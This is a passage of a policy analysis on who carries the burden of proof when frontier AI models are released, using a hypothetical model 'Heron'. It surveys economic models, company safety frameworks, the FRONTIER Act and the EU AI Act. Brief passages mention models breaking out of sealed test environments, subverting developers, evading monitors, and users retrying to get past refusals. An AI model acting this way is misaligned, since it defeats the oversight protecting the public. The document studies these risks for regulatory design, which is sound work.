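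*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models an applicant that has beliefs about its product but is not certain about it. The paper identifies a critical cut-off, and on each side of it the regulator's errors change in a predictable direction as the standard becomes stricter. The regulator can therefore choose a standard that balances wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals while accounting for who will apply.

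The supply of bad products also differs. Tetenov argues that it can be almost unlimited, since anyone could invent thousands of useless education reforms and hope that one passes by chance. Few companies can train a frontier model, and the one that trained Heron has already spent most of its money before it applies. Companies are therefore unlikely to submit large numbers of new frontier models, although one could cheaply produce many modified versions of Heron.

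Singh and colleagues prove that such incentives can keep out every company that breaks a rule while keeping every company that follows it, but only if every random mixture of rule-breaking models also breaks the rule. A checklist usually fails this condition. Suppose Heron must refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests about hacking and 90% of those about pathogens. One version refuses 100% and 82%, and another refuses 82% and 100%. Both fail, but if the company randomly sends half its users' requests to each version, the service refuses 91% in each category and passes. The company has improved neither version, and a criminal can keep asking until the version that is weaker on that topic answers.

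The mixture's expected profit is the average of the two versions' expected profits, so if neither version would make money, the mixture wouldn't either. Financial incentives therefore can't keep out both versions and still admit the mixture. A regulator could treat such mixtures as failures, but this would also exclude some companies that meet the requirements.

Bates and colleagues also suggest replacing a yes-or-no decision with a licence that allows more profit when the evidence is stronger. The regulator would set the profit limits so that a company with a bad product could expect to earn no more than it spent on testing. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends this approach to experiments that change as results arrive, in which a regulator decides how widely a company may sell a treatment. Staged release of Heron could work similarly, with more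 users given access as the evidence improves. But limiting profit would not prevent harm in the early stages, since one of the first 500 users could still extract attack code.

### Fixing the standard in advance

A developer with the burden of proof also needs to know when the regulator will stop asking for more. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, trace how this changed in American drug regulation. At first, companies could essentially sell a drug whenever they liked. After a toxic solvent in the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data first, and the FDA gradually gained the power to demand more. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, a 1962 law strengthened the FDA's control again and allowed the agency to commit to a standard before research began.

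In their model, a company pays for research and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. A regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

- The company decides when to stop testing and makes one request, which the regulator must accept or refuse.
- The regulator can keep asking for more research.
- The regulator commits to a standard before the research starts.

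The regulator and the company are both better off when the regulator commits to a standard of evidence than when it is free to ask for more. The regulator doesn't pay for the research, so without a commitment it keeps demanding more evidence, and the company abandons some products that further work would have shown to be good. A regulator that can commit chooses a somewhat lower standard, and the company continues testing for longer.

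Whether the regulator should have even less power depends on how much research costs and how much is lost through delay. If both amounts are negligible, a fixed standard produces the best result. If the company makes a single request instead, it stops testing as soon as the regulator would just barely approve. For Heron, that point is a 1% chance of danger, where the expected value of release is zero, so the public gains nothing on average from the testing. When either amount is large enough, however, the single request is better for society as a whole because the company abandons fewer good products and releases good ones sooner.

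This result supports a published standard and a limit on new demands for evidence, but it does not support giving the regulator the burden of proof or allowing release whenever the evidence is unclear. In the model, the regulator can refuse any product that it expects to do more harm than good, even when the company makes a single request. The model also assumes that everyone sees all the research and that the two sides begin with the same beliefs, so the developer has no private knowledge.

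### Four ways to divide the burden

With two stages and two possible parties, a legislature can allocate the burden of persuasion in four ways.

| Burden at interim check / final determination | No evidence at the interim check | No evidence at the final determination | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer / developer | No limited access | No general release | Safe models never get the access that would produce better evidence |
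| Regulator / regulator | Limited access | General release | Developers benefit from not testing, and dangerous models reach the public |
| Regulator / developer | Limited access | No general release | "Limited" access grows or never ends |
| Developer / regulator | No limited access | General release | A small early success leads to a large release |

The panel can compare the two options using the base rate, its best estimate of danger when it knows nothing about a particular model. The default at each stage should be whatever the panel would choose on that figure alone. If the base rate is 10%, general release with no evidence would have an expected value of −9 units. That rate is far above the 1% ceiling for release, so the developer should carry the burden of proof at the final determination.

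At the interim check, who should carry the burden of proof depends on how much harm limited access could do. If it could do 1% of the full harm, the interim ceiling is about 12.4%, and the regulator can carry the burden. If it could do 5%, the ceiling is 7.9%, so the developer should carry it.

**The developer carries the burden of proof at both stages.** This is the safest allocation when even limited access could do serious harm, but it can block the release of a safe model, because the developer may be denied the real users whose data it needs to prove safety. A lower standard of proof at the interim stage avoids this, as long as the developer only has to show that giving 500 users access for eight weeks is acceptable.

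It makes sense for the regulator to carry the burden of proof at both stages if the base rate is well below 1%, or if someone can undo most of the harm later. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare approval before release, later withdrawal, and liability (payments for harm done). They recommend lenient approval without liability for products that bring large benefits to people other than the company, and liability for products that bring little such benefit, to discourage excessive experimentation.

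In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that rules applied after the fact, especially liability, do better than prior restrictions in most scenarios, but that the best approach depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefit. Neither withdrawing a model nor holding its developer liable could make up for a pandemic, so relying on rules applied after the fact suits ordinary software much better than a model that might help design a pathogen.

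If the burden of proof shifts between stages, the regulator must first justify keeping Heron from its 500 users, and the developer must later justify releasing it to everyone else. This fits the case for a lower standard of evidence at the interim stage, and limited access produces evidence that a test team can't. If that evidence never arrives, the expected loss is 0.45 units instead of 9, assuming a 10% base rate and 5% of the full benefit and harm during limited access. But the developer may be happy to stay at the interim stage if 500 users become 5 million paying customers. The law would have to cap the number of users, forbid sharing the weights, and end access on a fixed date unless the developer makes its case.

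If the developer carries the burden of proof for a small trial and the regulator carries it for general release, the developer faces the stricter rule when few people are exposed and the more lenient one when millions are. Once the developer has shown that a small trial is acceptable, it can release Heron generally unless the regulator proves danger. Accelerated drug approval has a similar weakness. At a 10% base rate, a model that passes the interim check on evidence that later proves worthless still has an expected value of −9 units if released. This allocation matches the base rate only in the unusual case where the interim ceiling is lower than the final one.

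The 10% base rate is invented, and nobody knows the true rate for frontier models. Leniency can also raise that rate by attracting worse applications. A developer with good results would usually present them, so missing evidence is usually a bad sign. Unless someone can show that the base rate is below 1%, these points favour making the developer justify general release. The regulator can carry the burden of proof at the interim check if limited access is small and reversible.

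Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a similar two-stage problem, in which some information appears only after an activity has begun, when stopping it is costly. They identify conditions under which a regulator should promise not to review the activity again. Such a promise would be hard to justify for Heron, because limited access is largely meant to produce new evidence for a second decision.

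### When the deadline passes

A deadline, or the lack of one, can reverse the burden of persuasion in practice. A developer that must prove safety can release its model without proving anything if the law allows release after 30 days of silence from the regulator. Where the regulator must prove danger, it can still block the model indefinitely without evidence if the model stays on hold until the regulator rules.

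De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, proposes release on expiry. The article concerns an American review in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy wants a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and explains why. Before then, the government would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes:

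- release;
- release with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length to obtain more evidence;
- restriction under a named legal power.

A regulator with doubts could therefore still delay a model, but not by staying silent. This is a strong safeguard against officials avoiding decisions because they would have to defend them. It also suits the review that De Mooy discusses, which is voluntary and gives the government no licensing power.

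An overworked regulator could release models it hasn't examined. Sexton reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models, has a budget of $15 million, which is too little for systematic assessment. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. A developer could also exploit the deadline by submitting its most important results on the last day.

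Suppose the regulator runs out of time to review 200 models, and that releasing a safe model gains 1 unit while releasing a dangerous one loses 99. If 10% are dangerous, releasing them all gains 180 units from the safe models and loses 1,980 from the dangerous ones. Holding them all loses at most the 180 units. If only 0.5% are dangerous, releasing them all gains 199 units and loses 99. Releasing by default when the review period expires is therefore reasonable for products that are rarely dangerous, but holding is better for those with a substantial chance of catastrophe.

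A rule that keeps a release on hold when the regulator's deadline expires needs a safeguard against delay. The clock could start when the developer submits a complete application and pause only while the regulator is waiting for the developer to answer a question. If the regulator then misses the deadline, the case could go automatically to an outside panel with two weeks to decide. The 500 users could keep their access in the meantime, provided the evidence still supports it. This would press the regulator to decide on time without exposing the public to an unexamined model.

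A deadline also means little if officials can keep extending it. Sexton says that decisions to block or release a model should be time-bound and reversible where possible, but the memo doesn't specify what happens when a refusal expires. If the developer may then release Heron without further approval, the regulator has to justify each renewal. If Heron stays on hold until the developer reapplies, the time limit only gives the developer a right to another decision.

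### Making either choice less harsh

Whichever side carries the burden of proof, a legislature can reduce the disadvantages by giving the other side some of the work. If the regulator must prove danger, the developer should still have to run specified tests, report all results and let outsiders repeat a sample of the tests. If the developer refuses, the decision-maker should infer that the missing evidence would have been unfavorable. This makes it harder for the developer to benefit from not looking for dangers, although the regulator would still lose if the developer cooperated fully and the results remained unclear.

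If the developer must prove safety, the regulator should first have to name the dangers that concern it. No developer can show that Heron could never hurt anyone, but tests can address whether a user with a biology degree can get past the safeguards and obtain a working protocol. The regulator could add a new danger later, but only if it explained what had changed. This would also apply Henry and Ottaviani's result about fixing the standard in advance.

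A regulator's written reasons for a refusal should be specific enough for the developer to act on. For example, the regulator might write that Heron's monitoring missed 3 of 50 planted attacks when the published limit was 1, that this leaves the claim about cyberattacks unsupported, and that the company can reapply after fixing the fault. De Mooy would require the government to disclose the evidence, reasoning and standard behind a decision, with only narrow redactions for national security, and to explain how the developer can get a restriction lifted.

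De Mooy would also allow an appeal to a different government authority, but an appeal can accidentally reverse the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove to the panel that Heron is safe, but the government has to prove on appeal that it is dangerous, every developer with an inconclusive case would have reason to appeal. To prevent this, the law could have the reviewers ask whether the panel followed the published standard and had evidence for its findings, while the developer keeps the burden of proving safety.

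The law must also specify what happens while the appeal is pending. For general release, a hold is usually safer because it is easier to reverse than a release. But the appeal then has to be fast. If it takes six months and newer models have overtaken Heron by then, the developer can win the appeal and still lose most of the model's value.

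## What do company policies and laws now require at each stage?

In December 2026, neither American nor EU law requires a frontier developer to get an official's approval before it releases a general-purpose model. Developers decide for themselves under policies they wrote. The laws mostly require them to publish those policies, assess the risks and report serious incidents, though the EU can also restrict a model after its release. Heron's developer would therefore use its own policy to decide whether the evidence supports release, while an official who wanted to stop the model would have to meet whatever standard the law sets.

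### Anthropic's two assessments and what replaced them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have an unusually clear interim check. Under the October 2024 version, the company first made a *preliminary assessment* of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had examined in full. A model met this standard if it was at least four times ahead in *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If neither was true, Anthropic did not have to test the model further.

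Otherwise the model went on to a *comprehensive assessment*, in which Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant capability threshold. If the company could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. The preliminary assessment measured only how much had changed, which takes little effort.

Anthropic had to compare each new model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so it could not avoid another assessment by taking small steps. Suppose it had trained two models in a row, each three times ahead of the one before. The first would not have needed the assessment, but the second would have, because it would have been nine times ahead of the last model to go through one.

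Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, centers on two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the risk from the company's models and how well its safeguards address that risk. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

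The argument for that condition is that H, the harm in the release formula, should include only the harm that a release adds. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding Heron back prevents less harm. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and then none of them pauses. A rival's progress is also no evidence of whether Heron is safe, so a company that relies on this argument is accepting a higher risk and should say so.

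### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

Under the old Anthropic rule, doubt was enough to trigger stronger safeguards, while other rules require someone to show that a danger is present. The two kinds of rule can look similar when a test is good, but they lead to opposite results when it is poor.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models can help a non-expert build a biological weapon, and a weak test detects this ability in half of them, with no false alarms. The test flags 100 models and clears 900, of which 100, or about 11%, have the ability. If a company must apply safeguards unless it is 95% confident that a model lacks the ability, it must apply them even to the 900 cleared models. If it must apply safeguards only when a test has shown the ability, it can release 100 capable models without them.

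If a test finds the ability 95% of the time, only 10 of the 810 models it clears (about 1.2%) have the ability. Both rules then let the company omit the extra safeguards for all 810. A "cannot rule out" rule therefore gives the company a reason to improve its test, while under a "has shown" rule a better test can only lead to more restrictions.

The "cannot rule out" rule places safeguards on many harmless models, and whether that is reasonable depends on how much loss the safeguards cause. At a loss of 0.1 units per model, safeguarding all 900 cleared models would lose 90 units, less than the 99 lost through one dangerous release. Banning all 900 instead would forgo the benefit of the 800 models without the ability. A company or regulator can therefore accept "we can't rule it out" more readily as a reason for safeguards than for permanent refusal.

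### OpenAI's review before each stage

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model is *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before deployment, a High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

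Automated tests come first. An internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude from the results that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that the company needs a slower and deeper investigation. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the Astra model "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting this framework and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

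OpenAI has since described a three-stage process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model starts in research, where staff train and test it in sealed environments. It then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. It needs a safety review before each move. The review before internal deployment closes a gap noted at the start, that companies often use a model internally before any stated check.

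OpenAI relies on different evidence at different stages. During training, when it is less sure that a model's aims match its developers', it depends more on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed system. As access to the model widens, evidence about the model's own behaviour matters more. This fits the earlier argument for accepting weaker evidence at a stage that can do little harm.

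The standard a model must meet is much less precise than the sequence of stages. OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", but gives no numerical threshold. OpenAI also says in its post that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but does not specify how often someone outside the model's own team has to agree.

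In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a check at an even earlier stage. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Under such a rule, a run would stop by default unless the developer produced the documents. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

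Outsiders now examine some of this evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- training did not reward the models for subverting their developers;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
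- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim is specific enough for evidence to count against it, unlike a standard such as "sufficient". Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. A reader could then draw the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

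As thezvi points out, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The assessors also only produce a report, so OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company's interim test uses an *alert threshold* below each level to flag a model that might reach that level before the next round of testing. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, but it does not mean the company has found the model to be dangerous.

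If the model has reached a critical level, the company must write a safety case showing that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It cannot make the model generally available until a corporate governance body judges that case adequate. At the interim stage, even a borderline result is enough to require more work, and the developer carries the burden of proof before general release.

How well the alert works depends on the gap between the alert level and the critical level. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test, the critical level is 60, and models gain up to 15 points between tests. An alert at 45 gives enough warning, because a model that scores just below it can't pass 60 before the next test. With an alert at 55, a model could score 54 without triggering it and reach 69 by the next test. If progress speeds up, the company has to lower its alert thresholds or test more often.

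Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, has separate tests for a trial and a release. In a trial, which it calls a *controlled deployment*, a limited percentage of a product's users get the model. Meta first carries out a preliminary assessment if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than those it has deployed before. If the assessment "reveals" materially higher risk than earlier assessments indicated, Meta must add safeguards before the trial. Otherwise the trial can go ahead, even if there is still doubt about the risk.

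A percentage limit also differs from a limit of 500 people because it doesn't cap how many people could do harm during the trial. The earlier case for a low interim bar depends on that number. If a product has a billion users, one percent is 10 million people, and nobody has vetted them.

Comparing each model with earlier ones can let risk rise gradually. Suppose Meta considers a 40% increase in risk too small to be material, and each of four successive models is 40% riskier than the last. The fourth would be about 3.8 times as risky as the model that preceded the first. Anthropic's old rule avoided this problem by measuring change from the last full assessment.

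Meta's release test uses fixed thresholds, which limit the creep. Staff first assess the model without its safeguards and with the tools that users would have, to estimate an upper bound on the risk. They then place the model in one of three classes.

| Class | What the model could do | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | May deploy |
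| High | Could substantially contribute if deployed | Deploy only with validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Could contribute during development itself, or uniquely enable a scenario with a risk that Meta can't mitigate | Also stop development unless the risk is acceptable |

The word "could" makes this test somewhat like a "cannot rule out" standard. The critical class also includes new catastrophic risks that Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". The company therefore bears the burden of uncertainty at the final stage, though a team could reduce that burden by deciding that a contribution was not "substantial".

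The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve release. Both work for Meta. Another part of the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta publishes its findings in a report "in connection with the deployment", so outsiders may see the argument only once the model is available.

Meta also presumes that a model keeps its risk class after minor changes, including new tools, even if the changes increase its dangerous abilities. The updated model must have at least equivalent safeguards. The presumption saves Meta from repeating every test after every update, but it is doubtful for tools that add new abilities. It makes most sense for a model well below the next class.

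### What counts as acceptable?

All four companies use words such as "unlikely", "sufficiently" or "acceptable" where the release formula needs a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment of company policies, scored every provider below 25% on defining its risk tolerances. The scores measure what the policies specify, not how dangerous the models are, and they predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

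The gap still matters in practice because two executives who accept very different levels of risk can both sign a statement that the safeguards are sufficient. If they first had to write down the highest risk they would accept, as a number, their disagreement would be visible before anyone saw Heron's results.

### The voluntary federal review

Executive Order 14409 established the voluntary review that De Mooy discusses, in which officials get access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The government hasn't published the framework for this review, so developers can't tell in advance which results would count as a failure, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

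If officials are still unsure on the thirtieth day, the developer may release the model. De Mooy's proposal for release on expiry would therefore mainly add reasons and a fixed list of outcomes to what already happens. Thirty days might be enough for a quick level 1 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale, but not for level 2.

In August 2024, before the order, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The institute could test the models and suggest improvements. These agreements help with the burden of production, because officials no longer have to rely only on a company's own results. They do not change the burden of persuasion, because the Center cannot refuse a release.

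### The FRONTIER Act's two emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a much more formal process. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model by issuing a provisional order and then a final one. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Under the bill, a developer could release Heron without a licence if it published a report on the model's uses, limits and risk assessments by the time of release. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, so a trial with 500 testers might not require the report. The developer would have to publish it if the 500 were mostly ordinary customers.

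The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, a private body that assesses whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is close to the release formula, but doesn't set a value for either loss. The organisation would report at least every six months. Developers wouldn't need its approval to release a model under the bill, though the Commerce Department could write rules requiring some corrective action. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours.

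The two orders differ mainly in how much work the Secretary has to do before issuing them.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding of the same risk, with the facts and main reasons |
| Technical assessment | Not needed | Needed if the Secretary has published relevant methods |
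| What comes first | Notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | A provisional order still in force, and either a decided hearing or no request for one |
| Length | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable for up to 90 more on a new finding |
| Hearing | On request within 10 days, with a decision within 30 days of the request | No separate hearing |
| Court review | None until a final order, except for constitutional claims | Federal district court in Washington, with an expedited appeal |
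| Publicity | Notice to Congress within 3 days | Notice to Congress within 3 days, and publication with redactions |

**What the Secretary must find.** The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending".

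Read literally, this standard is lower than it sounds, because the risk must be present or impending but the disaster may be years away. A Secretary could argue that a 1% chance of mass deaths is a material risk that exists today. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean harm is close and likely, because otherwise the word adds nothing. If "material" meant more likely than not, the Secretary would have to leave a model with a 10% chance of danger on the market. The bill gives no percentage, so much would depend on how the Secretary and the courts read these words.

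Both orders use the same description of danger, but the first requires only a preliminary determination that needs no technical assessment, while the second requires a written finding. Nuclear licensing similarly requires "reasonable assurance" at both stages.

For the hearing, the Secretary has to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules, which use it for a similar purpose, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. Under those rules, an agency can suspend a contractor temporarily on adequate evidence but needs a preponderance of the evidence to bar the contractor for a longer period. If the courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary could lawfully restrict a model that was probably safe.

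The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also judge it. The deadlines offer more protection. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on Heron's developer on day 0.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | Last day to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
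| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, if that comes before day 45. A developer that applied on day 1 would have a decision by day 31, and the order would end by day 38 unless the Secretary had made it final. If the Secretary never decided, the order would lapse on day 45, even if the model were dangerous. The Secretary could not issue a final order without a decision, and could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

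**Court review.** The burden effectively shifts in court. A judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge would review whether the Secretary had considered the relevant facts and explained the decision rationally, not whether Heron was in fact dangerous. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

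A provisional order that lapsed without a final one might never be reviewed, except on constitutional grounds. A 45-day delay could be expensive for a company about to launch a model. The quick outside review suggested earlier would give companies more protection without requiring more evidence for a first order. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require a judge's decision before a model could be blocked.

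**Narrowing and ending an order.** An order could cover certain users, purposes or safeguards instead of the whole model. It would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would solve the problem. The Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those criteria or the imminent risk had passed, and would have 14 days to answer any request to lift it. The bill doesn't specify who carries the burden of proof on such a request.

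Unless it provided otherwise, the order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. A developer could not avoid the order by making a trivial change, but the order could also cover an improved version that no longer has the fault. The developer would then have to ask the Secretary to lift the order for that version.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. The same section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would need to make a new finding each time a temporary order was renewed, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. There is no limit on renewals, so an order could last for years.

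### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft combined rules for frontier models with a three-year block on state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Obernolte's office, presents the later bill as a national, risk-based framework.

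The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, 2026). AI legislation in general had got little further by autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Trahan may advance a new version of the bill without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her 19 November outline would also let state laws that are more protective survive, whereas the original bill would have blocked new state obligations on audits, transparency and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trahan had not released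 the full text by the end of November, so the emergency orders could change too.

This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Democrats will control the new House. A rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a company reported a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so it might not have qualified. A power that depends on an incident also comes too late to stop a first release, although officials have firmer evidence after an incident.

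### The European Union

EU law comes closer to requiring a safety case before release. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from its most advanced capabilities, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. To avoid the stricter rules for such models, the developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission may reject an unsubstantiated claim.

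A developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the details to a code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies.

Under the safety chapter, the company runs lighter tests during development, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it chooses. The trigger points can be based on time, computing power, stage of development or number of users. Before placing the model on the EU market, the company must complete a full assessment, normally including tests by independent outside evaluators, and write a report for the Commission's AI Office.

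The company itself judges whether the systemic risks are "acceptable", and it may not proceed until it determines that they are. It writes its own criteria in advance, including measurable tiers of risk and a safety margin. If the risks are unacceptable, or may soon become so, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. The chapter applies the same test to further development and use, so a signatory can't wait until release to assess the risks.

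The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. Limited access could count as placing a model on the market if the company supplies it commercially, even free of charge. Heron's developer might then have to complete the full assessment before giving its 500 users access, because the EU requirement depends on market entry, not the number of people exposed.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It needs stronger evidence to take stronger measures. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission if the panel has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then evaluate the model, and can require safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated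 concern".

The Act is less clear about the evidence needed for the strongest step, which is making a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may require this where it is "necessary and appropriate", but the Act doesn't repeat the words "serious and substantiated concern" for these measures. It also sets no expiry date for them, unlike the 90 days in the American bill. A developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, where the developer would argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a demand for safeguards.

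### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about the risk. The state does not approve models or set a limit on how dangerous they can be.

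The law therefore gives legal weight to the companies' vague wording. If a framework requires "sufficient" safeguards, the state would have to prove that the company failed to meet a standard it largely defined itself. A precise framework exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one, which gives companies a reason not to publish numbers. A law could correct this by requiring every framework to include a figure for acceptable risk.

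New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has passed its own frontier safety bill, SB-315. Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois measures as targets of the FRONTIER Act's original block on state rules.

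| Rule | Interim trigger | Final test | Who decides | Who must show what | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 (replaced) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Model "unlikely" to reach a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company must show that the model falls short of the threshold | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Risk Report every three to six months | Assessment of risk and safeguards | The company | The company must explain its assessment | No promise to pause without a significant lead |
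| OpenAI | Safety review before internal use | Second review; safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk | Leadership, with advice from a safety group | The company must show that its protections are sufficient | The model does not advance |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold | Safety case shows "acceptable" risk | Corporate governance body | The company must make the case once a model reaches a critical level | Such a model waits |
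| Meta | Model likely to be more capable than earlier ones | Risk "moderate or lower" after safeguards | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Tests must reveal higher risk to delay a trial; the company must validate safeguards for release | The trial proceeds; a high-risk release waits |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Unpublished | The developer | Nobody has a legal burden of persuasion | Release |
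| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding of the same risk | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at the hearing | The order lapses |
| EU AI Act and code | Notification at 10²⁵ operations; lighter tests during development | Systemic risks "acceptable" before market entry | The developer; the Commission can intervene later | The developer must assess and document; the Commission must justify restrictions | Hold until the assessment is complete, then release unless the Commission acts |
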